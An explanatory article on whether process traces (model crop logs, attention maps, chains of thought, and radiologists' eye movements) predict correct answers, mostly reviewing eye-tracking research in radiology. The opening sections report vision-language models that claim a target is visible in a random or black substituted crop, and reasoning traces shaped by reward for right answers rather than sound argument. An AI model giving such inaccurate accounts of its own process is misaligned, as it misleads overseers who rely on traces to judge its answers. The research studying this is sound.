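# Process traces that look like careful reasoning without predicting correctness

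## What would it mean for a process trace to show that an answer is reliable?

A process trace is an observable record of how a person or machine reached an answer. Examples include the path of a radiologist's eyes over a scan, a map of the image regions that most influenced a model's output, the reasoning a chatbot writes before it replies, and a log of the tools it called. People rely on these records when they cannot check the answer itself, because they assume that a careful process makes a right answer more likely.

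That assumption can fail. Some vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can request an enlarged piece of an image (a crop) before they answer. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two such models a question whose correct answer was "Mickey Mouse", but replaced the crops they requested with a random piece of the picture or a plain black image. Both models wrote that the target was visible in the crop and answered "Mickey Mouse". This can also happen without a replaced crop. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that crops the wrong region, misdescribes it and still gets the answer right. Models can answer correctly without a useful crop because the whole image stays in their input and the answer options can give hints. Anyone reading the log would wrongly conclude that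 the model had checked its answer against the crop.

### Where the traces come from

An eye tracker records gaze as fixations, which are pauses of the eyes on one spot, and dwell time, which is the total time the eyes spend on a region. The other traces come from a model's own workings and are harder to describe.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision-language model also cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token. Inside the model a token is a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one after another. Attention is the step at which a token draws on other tokens. The model computes a "query" vector *q* for the token it is updating and a "key" vector *k* for every token it can draw on, scores each pair by how well the two vectors line up, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

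weight on token *s* = exp(*q*·*k*ₛ/√*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the update. This weighting happens many times in parallel at every layer, so an answer has no single set of weights, and picturing them requires averaging. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, for instance, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) take the weights from the answer's tokens to each image patch, average them within a layer, rescale them to sum to 1 and lay them out on the grid of patches to produce an attention map.

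High weight on an image patch in an attention map doesn't necessarily mean that the patch affected the model's answer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) explains that such weight is usually read as focus on that part of the picture, but reports that models also put weight on irrelevant patches, which are in the same places whatever the word. When Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) moved attention off patches of this kind in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, the models' answers did not change.

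A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. The model produces text one token at a time, and each new token is added to the input for the next, so the model can build on what it has already written. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) recount the history of the practice in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. It began as a prompting technique, and adding "Let's think step by step" to a question was enough to elicit it. Researchers then trained models on traces the models had written themselves, keeping only those that ended in the right answer. Modern reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long traces and is rewarded when they end well. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the reward depended on the answer and the output format, not directly on the content of the reasoning.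 Such training favours whatever text helps the model reach right answers, whether or not that text is a sound argument.

Tool calls work differently again, because a model cannot run anything itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation before the model continues. In the zoom tool that Zhao and colleagues use, the request consists of the tool's name, four numbers that define a rectangle, and an optional label such as "the apple on the desk". The software crops the image to that rectangle and sends the crop back as the next message. A tool log therefore contains both real crops of the image and ordinary generated text, which includes the labels and whatever the model writes about the crops afterwards.

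### Four questions about one trace

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets 1/4. The answer is *correct*, but the working is not *valid*, because the steps shown are not a sound derivation of the answer. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. For a trace to be valid, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, require each step to be correct under the rules of the domain, and the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion.

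A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. If the pupil really did strike out the sixes, the working is faithful even though the method is bad. If the pupil copied 1/4 from a neighbour and filled in some working afterwards, the working is unfaithful, even if it is flawless. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing models by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes with it.

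A kind of working *predicts* correctness if, across many answers, those that show it are right more often than those that don't. Striking out digits fails this test because the trick works for only a handful of fractions, including 19/95. The teacher could not have learned this from a single exercise book.

With tools, faithfulness has the narrower meaning that what the model writes about the returned result matches the result. Zhao and colleagues use this definition, under which a model that zooms into the wrong place and reports that the object is not there has behaved faithfully. Hou and colleagues use the same word for whether the crop contains the object, which is closer to relevance. Terms vary for written reasoning too. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) sorts the criteria in use into groundedness, validity, coherence and utility, and notes that one step can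 fail several of them together.

These properties constrain each other only loosely. If a trace is valid and its premises are true, its answer is correct, which is why a proof that passes a proof checker is conclusive. But validity has to be checked, and Puduppully and colleagues point out that reasoning in ordinary language can rarely be checked mechanically. A trace that merely reads like a valid derivation guarantees nothing. A faithful trace may accurately record a bad method. A trace can also predict correctness without being valid or faithful. For example, if a model's after-the-fact justifications were more muddled whenever its answers were wrong, they would be unfaithful but still useful for detecting errors.

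### What a marker of care is worth

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and that 80% of its right answers come with some marker of care, say a zoom into the image before answering. That sounds like good evidence for the marker. Whether it is depends entirely on a number nobody has mentioned yet, the share of wrong answers that carry the marker too. Let it be 75%. Out of 1,000 answers:

| Weak marker | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share right |
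|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trace | 560 | 225 | 71% |
| Careless trace | 140 | 75 | 65% |

An observer who sees the marker should raise the estimate from 70% to about 71%, which is hardly worth the trouble of looking. Now keep everything the same except that only 20% of wrong answers carry the marker:

| Strong marker | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful trace | 560 | 60 | 90% |
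| Careless trace | 140 | 240 | 37% |

The estimated chance that an answer is right now rises to about 90% when the marker is present and falls to 37% when it is absent. The column of right answers is the same in both tables, so someone who collected only right answers, however many, could not tell the weak marker from the strong one.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a right answer start at 7 to 3. Seeing the marker multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the marker's frequency among right answers divided by its frequency among wrong ones. This ratio is 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, for the weak marker and 0.80/0.20, or 4, for the strong one.

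People do not naturally do this calculation. Psychologists measure the link between a cue and an outcome with Δp, the probability of the outcome with the cue minus its probability without it. Here Δp is about 6 percentage points for the weak marker and 53 for the strong one. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* reports that people tend to judge that the cue causes the outcome even when Δp is exactly zero. Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey (2019) report in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* that the error is worse when the outcome is common, as correct answers are for a model that is usually right. If 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong answers carried the marker, it would not help predict correctness, but "careful and right" would still be the largest cell in the table, with 560 of 1,000 cases.

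Most real signals are graded, such as seconds of dwell time, the sharpness of an attention map, or the length of a chain of thought. The usual summary is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. With the strong marker, the right answer has the marker and the wrong one lacks it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of such pairs. In another 32%, both answers have the marker or both lack it, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32/2 = 0.80. The weak marker scores 0.525, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.0.

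Correlation is the other common measure. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. The strong marker has a correlation of 0.57 and the weak one 0.06. Unlike AUROC, correlation changes with the model's overall accuracy, so correlations from an easy test and a hard one are not directly comparable. If the model were right 95% of the time, the strong marker would keep its AUROC of 0.80, but its correlation would fall to 0.31. Both measures also work best when accuracy consistently rises or falls with the signal, and can miss a signal where accuracy peaks at intermediate values.

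### Why traces might help, and why they might not

The best reason to expect traces to help predict correctness is that the work they record often improves answers. Nwadike and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, because a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, a single pass cannot in general carry out a computation whose number of steps grows with the problem. Writing down intermediate results and reading them back gets around this limit. Puduppully and colleagues' experiments with small models on synthetic arithmetic problems support this argument. On problems of fifteen operations, a model that had learned to write out its steps was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 24.7% for one that had learned to give only the answer. For images, *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first models to crop, zoom and rotate pictures within their chain of thought.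 It attributed large gains on perception tests to this technique, including a score of 95.7% on V*, a visual search benchmark.

A trace can also record a necessary step, and the absence of that step can be very informative. Suppose a question can't be answered correctly without reading a small sign in the picture, so every right answer involves a look at the sign, as do 90% of the wrong ones. If the log shows no look at the sign, the answer must be wrong. A log that includes one raises the estimated chance that the answer is right from 70% to only 72%. Traces of necessary steps are therefore more useful for identifying wrong answers than for confirming right ones. The opening case also raises the worry that a step that looks necessary may not be.

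Mann and colleagues found this pattern in attention. When they hid the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another, so the models depended on those patches. But they also used these patches when they answered wrongly. How scattered the attention was, measured by the number of separate hot spots on the attention map, had a correlation of 0.001 with correctness. OpenAI likewise warned that its models could misread an image and answer wrongly even when the tool calls had correctly advanced the reasoning.

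Training can also make a marker uninformative. Hou and colleagues describe schemes that reward a model for calling a tool, regardless of what it does with the result. Such a scheme pushes the frequency of tool calls towards 100% among both right and wrong answers, at which point an observer can't use a tool call to distinguish between them.

Difficulty causes a subtler problem, because hard questions call for more work. For example, a model might zoom in on 100 of 500 easy questions and 400 of 500 hard ones. Zooming raises its accuracy from 90% to 95% on the easy questions and from 40% to 50% on the hard ones. Across all 1,000 questions, however, the model is right 59% of the time when it zooms and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Even though zooming helps, an observer who didn't know which questions were hard would do better to trust the answers without it.

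## How can a radiologist look straight at an abnormality and miss it?

Radiology is a good test of gaze as a process trace because researchers can establish where an abnormality is and record whether a reader's eyes reached it. Diagnostic Imaging reported on a study in which experienced radiologists searched computed tomography (CT) scans of the lungs for nodules, small round growths that can be early cancers. A CT scan is a stack of cross-sections that the reader scrolls through. Of 992 correct detections, 990 lay within 50 pixels of a point where the reader had looked, so finding a nodule almost always involved looking at or near it. But readers also missed nodules within the area they had viewed. The weakest reader reported 47 out of 100 such nodules, and the strongest reported 103 out of 124.

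A looked-but-failed-to-see error occurs when someone looks directly at something visible and misses it. The name comes from road safety. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022) note in *Normal blindness* that drivers often insist after a collision that they looked where the motorcyclist was but saw no one.

### Three kinds of miss

Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) devised the standard way of sorting misses when they tracked the eyes of radiologists searching chest X-rays for nodules. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) describe the rules in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*. If the eyes never paused within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, the miss was a *search error*. If they paused that close but for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a *recognition error*, on the theory that the reader had failed to pick the nodule out of the background. If they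 stayed longer, it was a *decision error*, on the theory that the reader had picked it out but wrongly judged it harmless. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the eyes had reached the nodule in about 70% of the misses.

The 2.8 degrees are an angle measured at the eye, equal to about 3 cm at a viewing distance of 60 cm, so a reader counts as having looked at a nodule 1 cm wide after looking within 3 cm of it. Some allowance is reasonable because people can identify things slightly away from where they are looking, but nobody knows exactly how much to allow. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, cite one estimate of 3.5 degrees for faint nodules, and an experiment in which detection fell by half when the nodule was 5 degrees from the centre of gaze. Choosing a wider radius reclassifies some search errors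 as recognition errors, even if the reader's eye movements are the same.

The proportions may also depend on the kind of image. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that the three errors are traditionally thought to be about equally common in X-rays of bone, breast and lung. Stacks of slices could shift the balance towards search errors, because they give the reader far more to search and make each finding less ambiguous. Wu and Wolfe see signs of this shift but say the right studies have not been done.

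### The gorilla in the lung

In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video of a ball game and counted the passes. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a visible but unexpected thing while focusing on something else.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, and pasted a matchbook-sized picture of a gorilla into five slices of the final scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though viewers detected it easily in control tests. Twenty-five untrained viewers given the same search missed the gorilla even more often than the radiologists did. Expertise may offer some protection, or the untrained viewers may have had less attention to spare because they were learning an unfamiliar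 task.

Twelve of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it, for an average of 547 milliseconds. Wu and Wolfe give an average of 329 milliseconds. The two figures are consistent if Wu and Wolfe's average covers all 20 radiologists and counts the eight who never looked at the gorilla as zero, because 12 × 547 / 20 is about 328.

Under the three-part scheme, those eight made search errors. The label for the other 12 depends on the cut-off. Their average of 547 milliseconds is below the 600 that Kundel and colleagues used, which makes the typical miss a recognition error. But Wolfe puts the boundary at "about half a second", which would make it a decision error. The average also doesn't show the individual times, some of which may have been well over 600 milliseconds. Still, it is hard to believe that any radiologist recognised a gorilla, thought it over and dismissed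 it as normal anatomy, and Wu and Wolfe also consider decision errors unlikely here. Common sense can't rule out a decision error in the same way when the missed abnormality is a faint shadow on a lung.

### What the cut-off cannot separate

Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, used a cut-off of one second to separate recognition errors from decision errors. They tracked four experienced radiologists on 45 chest X-rays that contained 33 nodules. The readers looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, so none of the misses were search errors. Decision errors made up 65% of the misses and recognition errors the rest. The missed nodules did not seem to be the faint ones. In the wider test, with seven readers and 81 nodules, missed and detected nodules did not differ significantly in a measure that combined size, edge sharpness and contrast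 with the background.

Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) argue in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* that no single cut-off can be right for all abnormalities, because some take longer to recognise than others. A reader might stare at a confusing shadow for two seconds without making out the nodule in it, and under the scheme this would count as a decision error. Another might recognise a shape in 300 milliseconds but mistake it for a blood vessel, and this would count as a recognition error.

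Adamo and colleagues describe an attempt to classify misses without using dwell time. Radiologists talked through their search aloud, so researchers could hear whether they had considered a spot and rejected it. Researchers classed a smaller share of misses as decision errors with this method than with dwell time, which suggests that some long looks involved no conscious judgement. However, talking aloud also reduced the number of misses, so it probably changed how the radiologists searched.

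An eye tracker can show fairly directly whether a radiologist's eyes came within a chosen radius of a target. Researchers have to infer whether the radiologist then failed to recognise the target or misjudged it, and dwell time alone is weak evidence for that inference.

### Do gorillas tell us anything about tumours?

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested radiologists with abnormalities they might see in practice, in response to radiologists' objection that a gorilla is a poor stand-in for disease. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them still in training, to mark every lung nodule at least 3 mm across in a series of CT scans. The final scan also showed a breast mass 9.1 cm wide and lymphadenopathy (abnormally enlarged lymph nodes). When questioned after that scan, 33 radiologists (66%) reported no signs of breast cancer and 15 (30%) reported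 no lymphadenopathy.

Thirty other radiologists viewed the same scan with a checklist of possible findings. One (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymphadenopathy. None ticked either finding on a normal scan, so the checklist was not simply encouraging them to tick boxes. The comparison rests on one patient's scan, and the second group worked online on their own screens, but these limitations are unlikely to account for the fall from 66% to 3% in the share who missed the mass.

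Radiologists who found the mass had about as much experience as those who missed it (12.8 years on average against 12.1) and did about as well at the main task, finding 60% of the nodules against 58%. There was also no clear difference in gaze coverage, the share of the image they looked at. Average dwell time on the mass was 2,320 milliseconds for those who found it and 520 for those who missed it, but individual times varied so widely that Williams and colleagues judged the evidence insufficient. Even a solid difference would be hard to interpret, because radiologists naturally keep looking at a mass once they notice it, so longer dwell time may be a result of detection rather than its cause.

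Whether these misses count as inattentional blindness is debatable. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, reserve the term for objects that are entirely unexpected and irrelevant to the task. Many medical studies don't clearly meet that standard. A breast mass is a borderline case, because radiologists know they should report any serious abnormality, even when the scan was for something else. The distinction matters for hiring. People who do well on vigilance tests are less likely to miss a second target in a search, so an employer could select for that ability. But an analysis of 38 articles found little connection between cognitive ability and noticing something truly unexpected.

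The dispute matters less for the value of gaze as evidence, because radiologists also look at ordinary lesions and miss them. The radiologists in the study by Manning and colleagues were searching only for nodules, and they looked at every nodule they missed. Expectation also affects whether radiologists detect ordinary lesions. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions, in which routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew what kind of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

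### Misses after a first finding

Finding one abnormality can make a reader more likely to miss another in the same image. Adamo and colleagues estimate that these *subsequent search misses* account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. Radiologists used to call the effect "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that readers felt satisfied after finding something and stopped looking.

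Eye tracking suggests that stopping the search early doesn't explain most misses. In a chest X-ray study by Samuel and colleagues, readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. Recognition errors were also 20% more common when an image contained several abnormalities. In other experiments, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on those with one. Stopping early may still contribute, since in laboratory tasks, people who search for less time after finding one target are more likely to miss the second.

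A rival theory is that the first target uses up attention and working memory. In laboratory searches, people often miss a second target if their eyes land on it 200 to 500 milliseconds after landing on the first. They miss fewer second targets if the first disappears once they have found it. Another theory is that finding one target primes people to look for similar ones. People screening simulated baggage missed the fewest second items when the two were identical, such as two pistols, but they still missed some. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of these theories explains all the misses.

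The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure it. People tend to find the easier of two targets first, so the remaining one is usually harder, and they would miss it more often even if the first find had no influence. Correcting for this bias shrinks the effect but does not remove it. Some of what remains may come from reluctance to report abnormalities that readers did detect. Brunyé and colleagues describe later work in which an added nodule did not make readers worse at detecting others, but did make them less willing to report what they had detected.

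### Normal blindness

Wolfe and colleagues argue that people miss gorillas, second tumours, motorcyclists and typing errors for the same reasons. They say the processes that normally make vision fast and useful inevitably cause occasional misses.

The eyes rest on one spot for only 200 to 250 milliseconds before moving on. If 17 objects lie close enough to that spot for the viewer to identify any one of them, the viewer could process only 8 to 12 in that time, even at 40 to 50 objects a second, about the highest rate any researcher proposes. At 20 a second, which Wolfe and colleagues find more plausible for a moderately hard search, the viewer could process only four or five. A target can therefore be well within view and never receive attention.

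A viewer can attend to an object and still not recognise it. In the model, evidence builds up in parallel for several possible identities until one reaches its threshold. The thresholds are higher for unlikely identities, which keeps people from constantly seeing things that aren't there. A timer also ends processing if no identity reaches its threshold soon enough, so that the viewer can move on.

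Evidence for this timer comes from searches in which people look for both specific items, such as one particular shoe, and whole categories, such as any fruit. People take longer to recognise a lemon as a fruit than to recognise the shoe. When specific targets were more common, people missed category targets at seven times the rate of specific ones. Wolfe and colleagues infer that people had learned from the easy targets to move on too soon. They see no reason why people would have attended to the lemon less often than to the shoe. This inference is indirect, and Wu and Wolfe noted in 2019 that nobody had yet tracked people's eyes in this task to see whether they looked at the targets they missed.

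What viewers are looking for also affects what they notice. A radiologist searching for small, white, round nodules directs attention to such shapes and away from a large black gorilla. Viewers of the ball game likewise noticed the gorilla more often if they were counting passes by the team in black. Viewers also miss targets more often when they are rare. In an experiment that Brunyé and colleagues cite, detection fell from about 93% to 70% when the share of images containing a target dropped from 50% to 1%. Cancer appears in about 1% or fewer of screening mammograms.

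Viewers don't notice gaps in what they see, because even without close attention the visual system supplies a rough summary of the whole scene, and they experience a best guess at what is there. People also remember poorly where they have looked. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, viewers looked at a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark 12 places where their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked. A radiologist's sincere assurance of having checked a region is therefore weak evidence that they looked there, and looking may not have been enough to detect an abnormality.

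### Six ways of failing to see

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) replied in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* that a shared mechanism can hide important differences in what "failing to see" means. They distinguish failures of perception from later failures of memory, judgment or report.

| Failure | What happens | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The person sees the object but forgets it before reporting | After perception |
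| Confidence | The person sees it but is not sure enough to say so | After perception |
| Noticing | The person sees it without registering it | After perception |
| Degraded vision | The person sees only a smudge or a few features | Perception |
| No awareness | The brain processes it, but no conscious experience results | Perception |
| Total failure | Early visual processing fails, as it can during an eye movement | Perception |

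Some of these categories are controversial. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people can consciously see something without noticing it, and whether unconscious perception exists.

Experiments can separate some of the other explanations. Nartker and colleagues added trials without an unexpected object to measure how readily people say they noticed something when nothing was there. They also asked people who had answered "no" to guess whether the object was on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports that these people can still guess better than chance, and that people in these experiments lean towards denying that they noticed anything. Some inattentional blindness is therefore reluctance to report a faint impression. In a driving simulator, drivers sometimes failed to report a motorcycle they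 had looked at directly, and these misses were associated with the number of head movements they made between looking and answering. This suggests that they saw the motorcycle and then forgot it.

The same doubt applies to the radiologists, because researchers identified their misses by questioning them after the scan. In the study by Williams and colleagues, three of the 17 radiologists who reported the breast mass had answered "no" to at least one broader question about whether the final scan seemed different or showed anything else of medical interest. A radiologist who glimpsed something odd but distrusted the impression could easily have been counted as missing it.

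In all six cases, an eye tracker can record a gaze resting on a target that the reader doesn't report, but the remedies differ. Nartker and colleagues suggest changing the instructions or rewards if readers are too cautious. Rehearsal or reminders would help against forgetting. If the problem is perception, people need a better way of searching or objects that are easier to see.

### When a long look is a warning

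Dwell time carries some information about whether a reader's verdict is right, but a longer look can be a sign of error. In the study by Manning and colleagues, when readers correctly judged an area to be free of nodules, they looked at it for less than a second in 80% of cases. When they wrongly judged an area to be free of nodules, they looked for more than a second in 65% of cases. Looks of more than a second were therefore about three times as common (0.65/0.20) among wrong "no" verdicts as among right ones.

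If 5% of the areas that readers declare clear actually contain a nodule, the estimated risk is about 15% for areas they looked at for a long time and about 2% for areas they looked at briefly. This is probably because real nodules hold a reader's gaze even when the reader ends up rejecting them. Most of the areas that a reader studies and then dismisses would still be healthy, but they would be the best places for a colleague to check.

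When readers reported a nodule, how long they had looked at it did not help show whether they were right. Nearly 80% of the correct reports followed a look of more than a second, but so did nearly 80% of the false alarms. These percentages are rough because there were only four readers and 33 nodules. They still show that a long look can be a warning sign of a missed nodule when the reader reports nothing there, even though it can be almost useless for confirming a nodule the reader does report.

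## Does a more thorough search make a reader more accurate?

Radiology textbooks teach students to inspect an X-ray in a fixed order. One order for the chest is the windpipe, the hila (where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs), the lung lining and diaphragm, the outline of the heart, the lungs themselves, and finally soft tissue and bone. Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues (2015) explain the reasoning in *Systematic viewing in radiology*. A fixed order serves as a mental checklist, so the reader looks at the whole image and should therefore miss less. If that is right, gaze coverage (how much of the image the reader looks at) should predict correctness.

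However, full coverage can only prevent misses in which the reader's eyes never reached the abnormality. These made up about 30% of the misses in the 1978 study by Kundel and colleagues. Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 nodules and never looks near 9 of the 30 they miss. They have then reported 70 of the 91 nodules they looked near, or 77%. At that rate, they would find about 7 more by looking everywhere and still miss 23. Readers like those in the study by Manning and colleagues, who looked at every nodule they missed, would find no more.

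### Testing the textbook advice

Kok and colleagues first recorded the eye movements of 11 final-year medical students, ten residents (doctors training to be radiologists) and nine radiologists as they read chest X-rays. To measure coverage, they divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid and calculated the share of cells in which the reader's eyes paused for at least 100 milliseconds.

To measure how systematic a reader was, the researchers listed the cells in the order the reader first visited them and compared the lists from different images. They used the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer list. A reader who visits cells A, B, C, D on one image and A, C, D, B on the next has a distance of 2/4, or 0.5, because it takes two changes to delete B and insert it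 at the end. A distance of 0 means the orders are identical, and values near 1 mean they have little in common.

| | Students | Residents | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 62.9% | 57.5% | 49.6% |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Viewing time per image | 39.5 s | 27.7 s | 18.4 s |
| Images judged correctly | 74.6% | 85.5% | 91.1% |

The radiologists looked at less of the image than the students, spent less than half as long on it, and were right more often. When Kok and colleagues controlled for level of expertise, coverage was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = −.06). The radiologists were the most systematic of the three groups, but their order still changed a great deal from one image to the next (a distance of 0.85). Most radiologists say in surveys that they follow a fixed order, but earlier eye-tracking studies also failed to find one.

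This experiment is a weak test of the textbook advice. Kok and colleagues analysed only five X-rays. All five were normal because an abnormality would have drawn readers away from their usual path. Readers could therefore err only by calling a normal image abnormal, whereas full coverage is supposed to prevent missed abnormalities. The radiologists outscored the students by less than one image per person, and the differences between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Only 28 people had usable eye-tracking data, so the true correlation between coverage and performance could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3.

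In their second experiment, which did include abnormal images, Kok and colleagues randomly assigned 75 second-year medical students to one of three half-hour training videos. One taught the fixed order described above. Another taught full coverage by having students mentally divide the image into nine segments and inspect each one. The third taught students not to be systematic and to start with whatever caught their attention. After practising on five images, all the students searched 22 X-rays that contained 54 abnormalities.

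| Training | Coverage | Abnormalities found | Time until the eyes reached an abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever catches attention | 59.7% | 47% | 6.7 s |
| Fixed order | 64.6% | 45% | 12.0 s |
| Full coverage | 66.7% | 39% | 10.6 s |

The full-coverage group found the least disease, even though it looked at more of the image than the other groups. Kok and colleagues suspect that dividing the chest into squares that ignore its anatomy distracted the students from looking for disease. If so, the technique caused the harm, and a more natural way of covering the image might have avoided it.

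Across all three groups, students with a steadier viewing order covered more of the image, as the textbooks assume. But coverage correlated only weakly with the share of abnormalities found (r = .13). A correlation this weak could easily have arisen by chance, though the data would also fit a true correlation of up to about 0.4.

However, the students' viewing order barely changed. The average distance was 0.87 after training in the fixed order and 0.89 after the other two videos, so the experiment provides little evidence about what years of practice with a fixed order would do. Other training studies have had mixed results. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) describes one in which systematic viewing again increased coverage without improving students' readings, and another in which physician assistants got better at finding nodules after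 learning a specific pattern of eye movements.

### How much of an image has a reader covered?

A measurement of coverage depends on how much a person can take in around the point where the eyes rest. Vision researchers call this area the useful field of view, and its size changes with the task. Wu and Wolfe give the example of a clock face with one number out of sequence. Someone looking at the centre can read any of the numbers, but may need more than one glance to find the wrong one. The useful field is larger when the target is larger, and smaller when other objects crowd around the target.

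In *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules, Van De Luecht and Reed (2021) give a useful field of 5 degrees for chest X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT scans. A circle with a radius of 5 degrees has 3.4 times the area of one with a radius of 2.7 degrees, so a researcher's choice of figure could greatly change how much of an image the same eye movements count as covering. Wu and Wolfe therefore put little trust in absolute figures for coverage and are more comfortable with comparisons, such as whether a reader looked at more of an image under one condition than under another.

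How much a reader finds also depends on which parts of an image they search. Wu and Wolfe compare the radiologist to a cook looking for a pepper grinder, who doesn't check the floor because the grinder is never there. In a CT study they cite, radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue, but that part contained 75% of the nodules. A random 26% would have contained about 26% of the nodules, so knowing where to look nearly tripled the share of nodules in the area searched.

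A reader can look at a small share of an image and still search nearly all of the relevant area. Kok, Niehorster and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of gaze-display feedback on medical students' self-monitoring and learning*, examined gaze records in which students had looked at between 20% and 79% of a chest X-ray. In all of them, the students had looked at practically all of the lung tissue, the only part that mattered for finding nodules. The percentage of the X-ray they looked at had no meaningful correlation with their scores (r = −.09 during practice and −.04 in the final test).

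Coverage is more likely to matter in CT scans. In the study that Wu and Wolfe cite, a quarter of the nodules lay outside the part of the lung that readers searched, and readers rarely find a nodule they haven't looked near. Van De Luecht and Reed report that readers who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules. In one of the studies they reviewed, more experienced radiologists covered 17% more of the lung than less experienced ones and made 12% more correct detections.

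How a reader moves through the stack of slices may explain part of this. Radiologists known as drillers keep their eyes on one region of the lung while they scroll through the slices, while those known as scanners look across a whole slice before moving to the next. Van De Luecht and Reed report search errors, in which the eyes never reach the nodule, of 60% for scanners and 30% for drillers. But the drillers read about 45 chest CT cases a week, compared with 20 for the scanners, so practice could account for the difference. Wu and Wolfe did not think there was enough evidence to recommend either method.

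Coverage is therefore most informative when readers might leave relevant tissue unsearched, as they often do in a large stack of slices. A large unsearched area of lung is a good reason to doubt a verdict of "no nodules". On a single chest X-ray, almost everyone's eyes pass over the lungs, so coverage mostly reflects how much time a reader spent on the rest of the image.

### Showing viewers where they have looked

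People remember poorly where they have looked, so Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, tested whether using an eye tracker to show them the areas they had not searched would help. In six experiments, 109 people searched pictures for a faint coloured shape. In the first three, viewers could press a key to tint the areas they had looked at, or the areas they hadn't, but this did not make them more accurate or faster. In the fourth, a grey mask covered the picture and faded wherever the viewer looked. Searches took much longer but were no more accurate.

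Drew and Williams concluded that their one positive result, from the fifth experiment, was probably a fluke. After each answer, viewers saw the ten areas, out of 24, where they had looked the least, and could change their answer. They scored 0.79 with this feedback and 0.66 without it, measured as the share of targets found minus the rate of false alarms. But the areas shown included the target in only about 8% of the trials that had one, and viewers did no better on those trials than on the rest. The benefit also disappeared when Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more frequent targets.

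Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, recruited 369 undergraduates to search for rare targets, in most cases Waldo, a character hidden in crowded scenes in children's picture books. They scored the searches as Drew and Williams did. Scores rose from 50% to 64% when each part of the picture stayed dim until the viewer looked at it, and fell from 57% to 43% when each part went dim after the viewer looked away. Scores also fell when the parts brightened one by one on a timer. In a simpler search for a letter T among Ls, neither dimming method that used eye tracking had a clear effect.

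The fall from 57% to 43% probably happened because viewers could look at part of a crowded picture without searching all of it. Each part contained many figures, so a viewer could glance at one and move on, and the dimming then made the whole part seem finished. With the feedback, viewers went back to parts they had already visited 13% of the time, compared with 30% without it, and they gave up sooner when they hadn't found Waldo. Peltier and Becker could not confirm this explanation directly, but it fits the lack of an effect in the letter search, where each part held only one letter.

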